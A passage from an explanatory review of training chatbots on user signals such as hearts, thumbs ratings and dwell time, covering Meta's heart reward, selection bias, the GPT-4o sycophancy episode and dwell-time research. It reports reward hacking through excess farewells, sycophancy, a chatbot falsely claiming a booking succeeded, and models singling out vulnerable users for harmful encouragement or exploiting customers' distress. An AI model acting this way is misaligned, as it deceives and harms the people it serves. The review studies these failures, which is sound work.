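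This result is encouraging, but the experiment left out the main difficulty, which is that in live traffic the network can lower its loss by using the prompt alone. It could not do so here because Han and colleagues chose at random which answer to keep, so every prompt was equally likely to have a 1 or a 0.

### Training the generator directly

Some methods train the generator on outputs labelled good or bad, without a separate reward model. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) base the best-known method, Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), on a psychological theory of how people judge gains and losses. Like direct preference optimisation (DPO), KTO uses a log-ratio as an implicit reward. It subtracts a reference point, an estimate of how far the generator has drifted overall, and passes the result through the logistic function. Training raises this value for good outputs and lowers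 it for bad ones. The logistic function is nearly flat at both ends, so outputs with extreme rewards have little effect. This limits the damage from wrong labels but can also make training ignore hard examples. Developers can weight the two kinds of label to correct an imbalance, and a Llama 7B generator still did better with KTO than with DPO after the researchers discarded 90% of the good outputs. But they made their labels by splitting existing comparisons, so the results don't show how well KTO works with real thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024) object that KTO treats all the prompts in a batch as having the same reference level. Their method trains a second network to estimate each prompt's level, and it beat KTO in tests with T5 models of up to 3 billion parameters.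 *MR-Align* (2025) builds on KTO to make reasoning models more factual, and *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) adapts it to models that generate text by diffusion.

### Why Meta chose hearts

Han and colleagues trained a separate reward model, and their study covers the process from choosing a user signal to running a live test. They wanted a signal that was common enough to train on, clearly positive or negative, and linked to long-term satisfaction. To check the link to satisfaction, they compared users' reactions on their first day with whether those users were active again 8 to 14 days later. They adjusted for how much each person had used the chatbot on the first day, including to generate images.

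| First-day signal | Change in the odds of returning if the signal's share rises by 10 percentage points |
|---|---|
| Hearts | +8% |
| Thumbs-up | +5% |
| Thumbs-down | −7% |

These differences are modest. If a user who left no hearts had a 30% chance of returning, a similar user who put a heart on one message in ten would have a chance of about 31.6%. The figures also don't show that earning more hearts would bring more people back, because someone who already likes the chatbot is probably more likely both to leave hearts and to return.

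### A million examples, a tenth of them hearts

About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive a heart, so a random sample of a million messages would contain about 1,000 with hearts. Han and colleagues raised the share to 10%, which gave them 100,000 examples with hearts and 900,000 without. Each example contained up to ten earlier turns of the conversation, the user's latest prompt, the answer and whether it received a heart. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on these examples to score the outputs of a 70-billion-parameter generator.

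King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, explain why adding rare positives helps. An example with a predicted probability $p$ contributes information in proportion to $p(1-p)$, which is largest when $p$ is one half. When an event is rare, most predictions are close to zero, but they are usually higher for cases where the event happened, so those cases are more informative. Their data covered 303,814 pairs of countries in given years, of which only 1,042 were at war. They found that researchers could leave out nearly 300,000 of the peaceful cases with little effect on the conclusions.

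A model trained on such a sample predicts hearts far too often, but the error is easy to correct. The training data has 9 messages without a heart for every message with one, and live traffic has 999. The predicted odds are therefore 999/9, or 111, times too high:

$$\frac{p_{\text{live}}}{1-p_{\text{live}}} = \frac{1}{111} \times \frac{p_{\text{model}}}{1-p_{\text{model}}}.$$

If the model predicts a heart with a probability of 30%, the odds are 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. Dividing by 111 gives odds of 0.0039, so the probability in live traffic is about 0.4%. A prediction of 10% becomes 0.1%, and one of 50% becomes 0.9%. The correction subtracts $\log 111$, or 4.7, from every answer's raw score.

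The correction requires the developer to sample each group at random from the same traffic. If the hearted messages came from the whole year and the other messages only from last week, the network could learn to recognise old messages. King and Zeng warn against this kind of mistake, using the example of a study that takes its cancer patients from a hospital and its healthy people from the general population. Such a study would partly measure who seeks medical care.

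Subtracting 4.7 from every score doesn't change which answer scores highest, so a developer choosing the best of several answers can skip this correction. It matters when someone needs the probability itself, for instance to forecast how many hearts a new chatbot will get. *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014) notes that advertising depends on such forecasts because advertisers bid and pay for clicks.

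### Testing the heart model

Han and colleagues tested the reward model on 5,000 conversations that were newer than its training data. It scored a random message with a heart higher than a random message without one 85% of the time. This figure is hard to interpret because the two messages usually answer different prompts. In the goodbye and tax example, a network that ignored the answers reached 70%.

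A second test is more informative. Han and colleagues had ten versions of the chatbot answer the same 10,000 prompts and averaged the heart model's scores for each version. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in how often users gave hearts when each version was A/B tested. Since every version answered the same prompts, differences between prompts can't explain the correlation, so the heart model must have learned something about answers.

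The evidence has limits. With only ten versions, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.80 to 0.99. Averaging over 10,000 prompts also cancels errors on individual answers, but the generator trains on individual answers. Nobody had trained these ten versions to get high scores from the heart model, so they had not learned to exploit its mistakes.

Han and colleagues also read many of the messages and found that the ones with hearts tended to be encouraging, to end a conversation warmly, or to give facts that users thought were correct. However, the heart model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and they concluded it was probably useful only for improving tone and style. It also gave low scores to some appropriate refusals. Removing such examples with a safety classifier barely helped, so the researchers kept them and relied on a separate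 safety reward.

### The three-way test

The team trained three versions of the chatbot, which differed only in the weight on the heart reward. The weights on helpfulness and safety were always 0.7 and 0.3, and each of the three rewards had its own set of prompts. The team then randomly assigned each user to one version and collected at least a million prompts for each version.

| | No heart reward | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
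|---|---|---|---|
| Change in live hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average predicted chance of a heart | 2.21% | 2.60% | 2.93% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers on safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongful refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts are so rare that even a million prompts give an imprecise result. At the reported rates, the three versions received about 1,000, 1,097 and 1,280 hearts per million prompts. The 95% confidence intervals for the increases are roughly 1% to 19% for the smaller weight and 19% to 37% for the larger one. This calculation treats every prompt as independent, but one user can leave many hearts, so the true intervals are probably wider. The 28% increase would still be distinguishable from zero, but the 9.7% increase might not be.

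The heart model had predicted increases of about 18% and 33%, somewhat higher than the live results but within these intervals. The largest increases came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The 28% increase is 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. It doesn't show how the change affected users who never leave hearts. Han and colleagues had chosen hearts for their link with retention, but they report no effect on retention from this test.

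Helpfulness scores fell by 0.07 (4%) with the smaller weight and 0.25 (16%) with the larger one. The percentages mean little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary, but the differences can be converted into preference rates. Under the Bradley–Terry model, annotators would prefer the original chatbot's answer about 52% of the time when compared with the smaller-weight version, and about 56% of the time when compared with the larger-weight version. Han and colleagues judged the smaller weight a good balance.

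### "Bye! Sending love!"

Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, when the chatbot is saying goodbye. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. A satisfied user might have left the heart for the earlier help rather than for the farewell. But the heart model learned only that farewells and hearts go together, and the generator learned to say goodbye more often.

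The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% with the larger weight. Both versions trained for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions (such as "How can I help you further?") as the original. In one example, a user greeted the chatbot and it replied that it had been nice chatting. In another, a user kept typing gibberish and the version with the larger weight repeatedly said goodbye.

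The farewells probably account for little of the 28% increase in hearts. Even if each extra "bye" still doubled the chance of a heart, raising their share by about 2 percentage points would raise the total number of hearts by only about 2%. The chatbot's tone had also become more positive, as measured by a sentiment classifier, and the researchers noticed more cheerful language and exclamation marks. Some of the gain may also have come from closing remarks that don't contain the word "bye", such as wishing the user a wonderful day.

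Answers became only 1% longer with the smaller weight and 2% shorter with the larger one, although length often changes when a generator exploits a reward model. Han and colleagues had made sure before training that the heart model's scores were only weakly correlated with length (0.10), so longer answers would earn little extra reward. Developers can check other surface features the same way, but only those they think of in advance.

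To limit the farewells, Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer also meets a minimum helpfulness score. In the weighted approach they used, a large gain in predicted hearts can make up for a loss of helpfulness. With the minimum, a farewell would earn the heart reward when the user was leaving, but not in reply to a greeting. They have not yet tested this.

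## What biases does thumbs-up data bring?

To get a thumbs-up, an answer has to please a user who also bothers to click. Leaving aside misclicks and jokes, the chance of this is

$$P(\text{thumbs-up}) = P(\text{satisfied}) \times P(\text{clicks} \mid \text{satisfied}).$$

A classifier trained on thumbs-up data learns the chance that an answer satisfies the user multiplied by the chance that the user leaves a signal at all. Developers want to know the first factor. The second, called the propensity, can differ between two answers to the same question. Suppose a terse, correct answer satisfies 90% of the people who ask, and 1% of those satisfied users click thumbs-up. A warmer but less complete answer satisfies only 60%, but 3% of those click. The warmer answer gets a thumbs-up 1.8% of the time and the correct one 0.9%, so the reward model learns to score the warmer answer higher even though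 it satisfies fewer people.

Some biases in thumbs data come from differences in propensity like this one. Others affect satisfaction itself, because an answer can please someone and still be wrong or bad for them.

### Few users rate, and they are unusual

Companies rarely publish how often users rate answers. On the Meta AI chatbot, about one message in 1,000 gets a heart. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) of Cisco say that the share of interactions with any explicit feedback is often below a few percent. They say the users who rate are mostly either very pleased or annoyed, and that the annoyed are far more common.

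Suppose a chatbot satisfies 800 of 1,000 users. If 2% of the satisfied users click thumbs-up and 10% of the dissatisfied ones click thumbs-down, the developer sees 16 thumbs-ups and 20 thumbs-downs, an approval rate of 44%. A much worse chatbot that satisfied only 44% of its users would produce the same counts if 3.6% of both groups clicked, so the counts alone are not enough to tell the two chatbots apart.

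Morandi and Viswanathan cite a deployed system in which 34% of answers were good, judging by the ratings, compared with an estimated true figure of 83%. Both figures come from an earlier disclosure that Morandi co-wrote. The paper's own experiments are simulations, which take GPT-4's scores for a public dataset as the truth and generate sparse, biased ratings from them. The plain average of these ratings was 25 to 43 percentage points from the true value.

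A reward model only has to put answers in the right order, so a wrong estimate of overall quality does not by itself spoil it. It matters more whose tastes the ratings reflect. Someone who rates 50 answers a day has as much influence on the training data as 50 people who rate one each, and people who never rate have none. It also matters who rates which answers. In *Feedback Gerrymandering*, Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026) kept each person's workload and each item's number of judgements fixed and changed only who judged what. The scores that a model learned changed, although every judgement was honest. Chatbot users choose what to rate, so fans of role-play will mostly judge role-play.

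The mix of raters can also change over time. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They used a language model to find conversations that could distort users' beliefs, or in which users left moral judgements or personal decisions to the chatbot. These became more common over the year. One possible reason is that newer models made fewer basic mistakes, so users had less cause to complain about failed tasks. Emotional conversations would then make up more of the rated sample even if they were no more common in ordinary use. Sharma and colleagues could not determine how much of the increase this explains.

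Even when users give a rating, it may poorly reflect what they think. *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025) interviewed people about chatbots they had just used and asked them to rate the chatbots. The ratings correlated only weakly with the feelings people expressed in the interviews. A language model judged those feelings from the transcripts, so its mistakes may explain some of the mismatch.

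### Users rate the result and skip the steps before it

A user asks for a cover letter, and the chatbot asks which job it is for. The user names the job, receives a good letter and clicks thumbs-up. The question made the good letter possible, but in the training data it is a response without a thumbs-up. A classifier trained on many such conversations learns to score questions low and finished letters high. A generator trained on those scores will tend to guess the job and write the letter without asking.

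In data from Meta's AI characters, Nie and colleagues found that users often reacted to the final, concrete answer but not to the clarifying ones before it. The resulting reward models preferred wordy answers over clarifying questions. Meta's training method doesn't correct this bias, because it scores one answer at a time without accounting for how the conversation would have continued.

Users also tended to click at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common. As a result, a version of the Meta AI chatbot learned to say goodbye too often. Nie and colleagues believe this clicking habit also leads to the same kind of flattery that OpenAI had to remove from ChatGPT in 2025, but OpenAI's account of that episode doesn't mention the ends of conversations.

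### The task and the mood of the conversation

As in the example of goodbyes and tax questions, a reward model can predict thumbs partly by recognising the task. It then adds the same bonus to every answer to a prompt, which doesn't affect how those answers rank against each other but does distort comparisons across prompts. For example, Meta builds part of its training data by generating several answers to each prompt and keeping the best one only if it scores above a fixed threshold. If thumbs scores counted towards that threshold, the data would favour tasks whose users often give a thumbs-up, regardless of the quality of the answers.

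Nie and colleagues found that reward models trained on user signals also gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had sounded in earlier turns, and too little to the answer being scored. Someone who has just written "you're a lifesaver" will probably approve of whatever comes next. This bonus, too, is the same for every candidate answer, since all of them follow the same conversation, so it doesn't change their ranking. But if a developer trained the generator on whole conversations, the generator could raise all its later scores by putting the user in a good mood early on.

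In some products, a rating covers more than one answer. Sharma and colleagues treat thumbs ratings in Claude as applying to the whole conversation, so a thumbs-up after ten turns does not show which of the ten answers prompted it.

### Bad news and errors nobody sees

Users may click thumbs-down on a correct answer because they dislike what it tells them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tested how training on user feedback changes a chatbot's behaviour. In one simulation, a user asks a chatbot to book a ticket, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. When the chatbot reported the error, the simulated user tended to give negative feedback. After training on this feedback, the chatbot claimed that the booking had succeeded, tried to talk the user out of the trip, or carried on as if it had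 never tried to book.

The negative feedback was informative, since the user did not get a ticket. But training applied it to the sentence that reported the failure, which the chatbot had got right. Training can penalise a valid refusal in the same way, because the correct response disappoints the user. There is less evidence from real users about refusals, and it consists mainly of the low scores that Han and colleagues' heart model gave to some appropriate ones.

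The false claim of a booking earned approval because the user could not check it. Ratings from real Claude users show a similar pattern. Conversations in which users showed signs of having adopted false beliefs from Claude had a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. Some of these users had accepted elaborate conspiracy theories and thanked Claude for opening their eyes. But the share was well below average when users had acted on Claude's moral judgements or sent messages it had written, and many of these users said they regretted doing so. Users evidently give lower ratings when they notice a mistake during the conversation.

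Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with a moderate or severe potential for such harm also got more thumbs-ups than average in every subject area, whether or not any harm was visible. They can't say how the same users would have rated a more careful answer, and people may have liked these conversations for other reasons, such as feeling listened to.

*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes more direct evidence from an experiment by Sabour and colleagues, who gave GPT-4o advisers a hidden objective. The advisers raised the odds that people would choose the worse option by a factor of five to eight, yet people still rated them as helpful.

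Reward models built from comparisons may be less prone to this problem. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to get a chatbot to take over a user's judgement, and sampled 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used a preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, to pick the best ones. The picks were about as likely as the other answers to take over the user's judgement, so the preference model neither discouraged this behaviour nor favoured it as strongly as raw thumbs-up data would suggest. The prompts were artificial, so this result is not strictly comparable with the one from thumbs-up data.

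### Version 12 of Meta's characters

Meta released the twelfth version of its character model in November 2024. For each version, the team measured the win rate, or how often the preference reward model scored the new version's answer above the previous version's, separately for prompts from real users and internal testers. The last two columns of the table show how engagement breadth (regularity of use) and depth (amount of use) changed in week-long A/B tests.

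| Version | Release | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | September 2024 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | October 2024 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | November 2024 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | January 2025 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | February 2025 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | March 2025 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

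Version 12 had the highest win rate of any version on user traffic, but the reward model rated version 11 higher on internal traffic. Real users' behaviour supported the internal result, since depth fell by 2.9% (95% confidence interval −5.6% to −0.2%) and breadth hardly changed.

Nie and colleagues attribute the failure to overfitting of the preference reward model, which was trained on annotators' comparisons, not on thumbs. They say reinforcement learning pushed the generator towards answers that the reward model could not judge reliably. The gap between the two win rates was a warning sign that the generator had adapted to the user traffic behind the reward model's training data, and that the improvement would not carry over to other conversations.

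Their objections to thumbs are a separate finding. They argue that a generator could easily exploit a reward model trained on user signals, citing the skipped clarifying questions, the clicks at the end, the differences between tasks and the influence of earlier mood. They keep such models out of reinforcement learning because of both these biases and the failure of version 12. They don't say that thumbs caused the failure, or whether they trained version 12 on thumbs scores at all. Version 12 is therefore good evidence that a generator can overfit a learned reward, but weak evidence about thumbs in particular.

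After version 12, the team decided that win rates should stay below 65%, and ideally near 60%, but their results fit this rule poorly. Version 11's win rate on user traffic had exceeded the limit and the version did well, while version 14 reached 68.1% and produced the largest gain in breadth. The difference between the two win rates, which was 27 points for version 12 and 11 points for version 14, separates the failure from the successes better. But a rule based on a single failure may not hold for the next one.

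### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's experience with ChatGPT is the best-known case in which thumbs ratings may have damaged a product. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. One user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and was told it had potential.

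OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night to limit the problem, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. It said the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and of newer data. One change was an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company's "early assessment" was that each may have contributed to the sycophancy once they were combined. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy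 in check. It also thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because such feedback can favour agreeable answers. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

A simple example shows how a new reward can weaken an old one. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.5 lower than an honest one on the main reward and 1.0 higher on the thumbs reward. If the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, the flattering answer loses by 0.2, since −0.4 + 0.2 = −0.2. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, it wins by 0.1. Neither reward has changed its view of flattery, but the generator now learns to flatter. (OpenAI has not published its weights.)

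OpenAI's checks before release had mostly gone well. The automatic tests looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users seemed to like the new model in A/B tests. OpenAI judges these tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so the tests shared at least one bias with the training. If people give flattery a thumbs-up, a model trained on thumbs ratings will look better in a test that counts them.

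Some of the expert testers who chat with each OpenAI model before release said that this one's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers and released the model. It later called this "the wrong call" and promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good.

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a *New York Times* investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The update, which staff called HH, was one of several candidates. Four employees said users in the A/B test preferred HH's answers and were more likely to return daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found that HH went too far to keep conversations going and praised users too much.

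The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers worried more about tone and style. Three employees told the reporters that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries also state the cause more firmly than OpenAI does. They report that staff who examined HH found that its training had given too much weight to conversations that users liked. OpenAI attributes the sycophancy to several changes and qualifies its explanation with "may" and "likely". Neither account describes an experiment in which OpenAI removed only the thumbs reward and retrained the model, which would have shown how much of the sycophancy came from that reward.

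The thumbs data in HH's training can't explain all of the sycophancy, because it started before HH. OpenAI went back to a late-March version that staff called GG. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and the reporters count GG among them. GG may have been trained on thumbs data too. In its first statement, OpenAI described thumbs as part of how it normally teaches its models, but in its second, it presented the thumbs-based reward as an addition in the HH update. Both statements can be true if OpenAI had previously used thumbs in some other way, but it hasn't explained how.

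### Why developers still use thumbs

OpenAI's account of the failure still describes thumbs data as "often useful", because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Thumbs ratings cost the developer almost nothing, come from people who know what they wanted, and apply to the current model's answers. Annotators' comparisons are expensive and may need replacing within weeks, as shown by how quickly Meta's reward models went out of date.

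Thumbs also carry information about quality. In a small study, Nie and colleagues found that the scores of a model trained to predict thumbs-ups correlated highly with those of their preference reward model, and the two models gave similar win rates when comparing versions of the generator. The thumbs model's scores rose from version 7 to version 12, so they apparently did not reveal version 12's failure. Han and colleagues' heart model predicted which of ten chatbot versions would earn more hearts.

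Meta's team kept its thumbs model as an extra score for ranking candidate answers when building training data, but the preference model remained the main reward. Choosing among a few finished answers optimizes for a flawed score much less strongly than reinforcement learning does. Thumbs-down conversations are also useful without training a model on them, because staff can read them to find out what went wrong.

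### Manipulating only the susceptible users

Although a reward model trained on everyone's thumbs learns an average, a few unusual raters can still have a considerable effect when the generator can tell users apart, as Williams and colleagues showed in 2024. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct directly on simulated thumbs using KTO, collecting new conversations after each round. In one setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist to people tempted by drugs, theft or violence, among other things. Most simulated users approved of sound advice, but a small group, which the researchers call gameable, approved when the chatbot encouraged the harmful wish. Each user's description included hints about their character, such as being independent or easily convinced.

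Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage the harmful behaviour with them while giving the others appropriate advice. The arithmetic explains why. Suppose each user gives +1 to a reply they like and −1 to one they dislike:

| What the chatbot does | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96 |
| Encourages everyone | 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96 |
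| Encourages only the gameable 2% | 0.98 + 0.02 = 1.00 |

The third strategy gets the highest reward, and training produces it if the conversation contains enough clues to identify the 2%. The overall approval rate rises only from 98% to 100%, which a developer would probably welcome.

When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored the same as the original on standard public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, presumably because the test questions lacked the clues that triggered the harmful behaviour. The harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training, although the original model had been trained for safety and almost never gave them. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful when trained on gameable feedback. When the researchers let a trained model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the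 user.

Language models playing users gave all of this feedback, and the researchers had instructed some of them to reward harmful advice. The experiments show how training on such ratings affects a model, but not how many people would give them. Williams and colleagues argue that the number hardly matters if 2% of users is enough. Ratings from Claude users make it plausible that some real people approve of conversations that harm them, but these ratings don't show that any deployed chatbot has learned to single such people out.

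Recent chatbots can already exploit a user's weakness if someone asks them to. Jiang and colleagues gave 15 models, some of them from 2026, the role of a company's assistant and a sales goal that the customer couldn't see. In one case, an airline customer who was short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The assistant always recommended the refund when it had no sales goal, but with the goal it recommended the voucher "considering how tight things are right now". Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the company's goal, and 12 of them used a customer's distress or money troubles to do so. The exception was OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which pushed the goal in at most 2.1% of its replies. Across the nine open models, mentioning money trouble raised the rate of replies that exploited the customer's situation by 10.4 percentage points more than mentioning that money was no issue.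 These models were following instructions and weren't trained on thumbs-up ratings in the study, but the result suggests that such training would only have to reward most chatbots for exploiting a weakness, because they can already do it.

If the generator can't tell which users want validation, it may give more of it to everyone. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) trained models to be empathetic by rewarding them for user satisfaction, with some users secretly seeking validation. When the models could identify these users, they targeted them, as in the earlier experiments. When they couldn't, they became more willing to take any user's side in a dispute. They could still distinguish users who were at fault from those who weren't, but they endorsed both groups more often, including users who had explicitly asked them not to.

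## What does dwell time measure?

Dwell time is how long a user stays on an output or page before moving on. Few users rate an answer, but everyone who reads one spends time on it, and a product can record that time without asking the user. Search engines and recommender systems used dwell time to judge satisfaction long before modern chatbots, because clicks alone are unreliable. A person who clicks a search result has seen only its title and a few lines of text, so the click may reflect a catchy title or a high rank. If the person then stays on the page, the content was probably worth reading.

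The usual rule in web search is to count a click as satisfied if the visit lasts at least 30 seconds. The rule goes back to *Evaluating Implicit Measures to Improve Web Search* (Fox, Karnawat and colleagues, 2005), which collected satisfaction ratings through a browser plug-in while people searched. The ratings correlated strongly with what people did on the results page and after clicking.

### How the threshold varies

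*Modeling Dwell Time to Predict Click-level Satisfaction* (Kim, Hassan and colleagues, 2014) gives two examples in which the 30-second rule fails. Someone who searched for "abdominal aortic aneurysm" spent 55 seconds on a difficult medical page and was dissatisfied. Someone who wanted to know what to serve with chicken parm spent 19 seconds on an easy page and was satisfied.

To measure how often dwell time misleads, assessors judged whether clicks from the logs of a large search engine were satisfied. The final set had 3,204 clicks, half of them satisfied, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table shows how well a classifier predicted the assessors' judgements from different kinds of information.

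| Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Dwell time | 56.8% |
| Dwell time, and how it compares with typical times for such pages | 70.0% |
| Topic, reading level and features of the query, without dwell time | 73.7% |
| Topic, reading level, query features and dwell time | 74.2% |
| All of the above | 80.7% |

Dwell time alone predicted satisfaction only slightly better than guessing. Adding it to information about the page and query raised accuracy by half a point, which was not statistically significant. It became more useful when the classifier could compare the length of a visit with the typical lengths of satisfied and dissatisfied visits to similar pages. Some of that gain may have come from information about the pages rather than from dwell time, because the typical lengths were predicted partly from page length and layout.

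Kim and colleagues estimated these typical times from a much larger set of clicks, which they labelled automatically, counting a click as dissatisfied if the user then reworded the query. On easy pages, a visit had to last about 160 seconds before its length was more typical of satisfied users than of dissatisfied ones. This threshold was about 175 seconds for pages of moderate difficulty and over 200 for difficult ones. It also varied by topic, from about 210 seconds for pages offering technical help with computers to much less for shopping pages.

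These thresholds are far above 30 seconds partly because half the clicks in the sample were dissatisfied. In the assessors' original sample, satisfied clicks were nearly five times as common as dissatisfied ones, so in ordinary traffic many shorter visits are still more likely to be satisfied than not. The differences between kinds of page are more informative than the thresholds. Dissatisfied visits also lasted longer on difficult pages, most commonly over 50 seconds, compared with about 30 seconds on moderate pages.

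*Explicit In Situ User Feedback for Web Search Results* (Kim, Teevan and Craswell, 2016) asked users for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down whenever they pressed the back button to return to the search results. A dwell time of 87 seconds separated positive from negative ratings. People who found what they needed and closed the page never saw the question, so this threshold may not apply to them. *Personalized Models of Search Satisfaction* found that satisfied searchers behave differently from one another, so a single threshold also misclassifies some people.

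### Short visits that aren't failures

*Analysis of User Dwell Time by Category in News Application* (2019) argues that a reader can leave almost at once and still be satisfied. For example, a headline that names the winner of a mayoral election may tell readers all they want to know. Another reader may open an article only to enlarge its photo.

Homma, Seki and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis of Short Dwell Time in Relation to User Interest*, looked for such patterns in about 3.25 million clicks from Gunosy, a Japanese news app. Visits of five seconds or less made up 28% of the total. When the researchers grouped the app's users by what they read, the typical dwell time differed widely between groups:

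| Main interest of the group | Median dwell time |
|---|---|
| Idol groups and bikini models | 8.1 seconds |
| Cooking and lifestyle | 12.9 seconds |
| Entertainment | 22.2 seconds |
| Politics and domestic news | 26.7 seconds |

A system that maximised dwell time across all these users would favour politics over recipes, even if every reader was equally pleased. Dividing dwell time by article length would not correct this, because the correlation between length on screen and dwell time was only 0.088.

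Homma and colleagues also removed the short visits from each user's history and regrouped the users. About 31% of users changed groups, which suggests that the short visits contained information about their interests. Removing the same number of clicks at random would probably have moved some users too.

### Turning seconds into a score

In raw seconds, one ten-minute visit counts as much as forty 15-second visits. A recommender trained on raw dwell time therefore learns mostly from long items and from people who read a lot. In *Reweighting Clicks with Dwell Time in Recommendation*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2023) describe how they dealt with this in Top Stories, WeChat's article recommender.

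They argue that extra time means less the longer someone has already stayed. The step from 1 to 15 seconds may separate a mistaken click from a real reading, while the step from 601 to 615 seconds shows very little. Many recommenders take the logarithm of dwell time for this reason. The WeChat team used an S-shaped curve instead:

$$T_N = \frac{2.319}{1+e^{-(T-15)/20}} - 0.744,$$

where $T$ is the dwell time in seconds and $T_N$ is the normalised score. The curve starts at zero, is steepest at 15 seconds and flattens out at 1.575.

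| Dwell time | Logarithm | S-shaped score, as a share of its maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.00 | 2% |
| 15 seconds | 2.71 | 26% |
| 60 seconds | 4.09 | 86% |
| 200 seconds | 5.30 | 100% |
| 601 seconds | 6.40 | 100% |
| 615 seconds | 6.42 | 100% |

On the logarithmic scale, going from 1 to 15 seconds adds 2.71, while going from 601 to 615 adds only 0.02. But the logarithm keeps rising, so a system gains as much by stretching a visit from 200 seconds to 600 as by stretching one from 5 to 15. The S-shaped score barely increases beyond 200 seconds.

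The team took both constants from its own traffic, so another product would need different values. In that traffic, the logarithm of dwell time roughly followed a bell curve, and about two thirds of visits lasted between 15 and 200 seconds.

WeChat also stopped treating every click as a success. A click normally counted as a "valid read" only if the visit lasted more than 15 seconds, and visits under five seconds never counted. The team made exceptions to the 15-second rule for people who had clicked fewer than seven items in the past week, and for visits that outlasted the shortest 10% of visits to the same item. Without these exceptions, the recommender would have learned little from occasional readers or about short news items.

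In a seven-day A/B test on nearly 5 million users, valid reads and the S-shaped score together raised the click-through rate by 2.6%. People also saw and clicked more articles, but dwell time fell. Xie and colleagues accepted the drop because they wanted readers to get information efficiently "rather than be stuck in our system". The test included no survey of reader satisfaction, so the gain in clicks is only indirect evidence that the new score was a better measure.

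### Watch time as a precedent

For a video, dwell time is watch time. Recommenders that learn from reading or watching time are the closest large-scale precedent for training a chatbot on dwell time, and they have the same problem with length. The system records 120 seconds when someone gives up on a ten-minute video after two minutes, but only 60 when the same person watches a one-minute video to the end, even though the short video was probably the better recommendation.

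A developer can instead compare each visit with the usual time for that item, as Zheng and colleagues do with their watch time gain measure. Xie and colleagues object that this ignores how much time people actually spent. A 20-second view of a clip that people usually watch for 10 seconds gets the same relative score as a 20-minute view of a lesson that people usually watch for 10 minutes.

Training a generator on dwell time could cause a larger problem than training a recommender on it, because a generator can lengthen any answer it writes, while a recommender that favours long items can only choose from what other people have made. WeChat can also compare a visit with thousands of earlier visits to the same article, while a chatbot's answer is usually new and has one reader.

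### What happens while someone reads an answer

Dwell time increases with an answer's length, and a confusing answer takes longer to read than a clear one of the same length. A user may also spend more time on a wrong answer than on a right one because they are checking a suspicious claim. A short stay may mean that the answer failed, or that a short answer settled the question and the user left. More generally, *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that implicit feedback has no definite negative examples.

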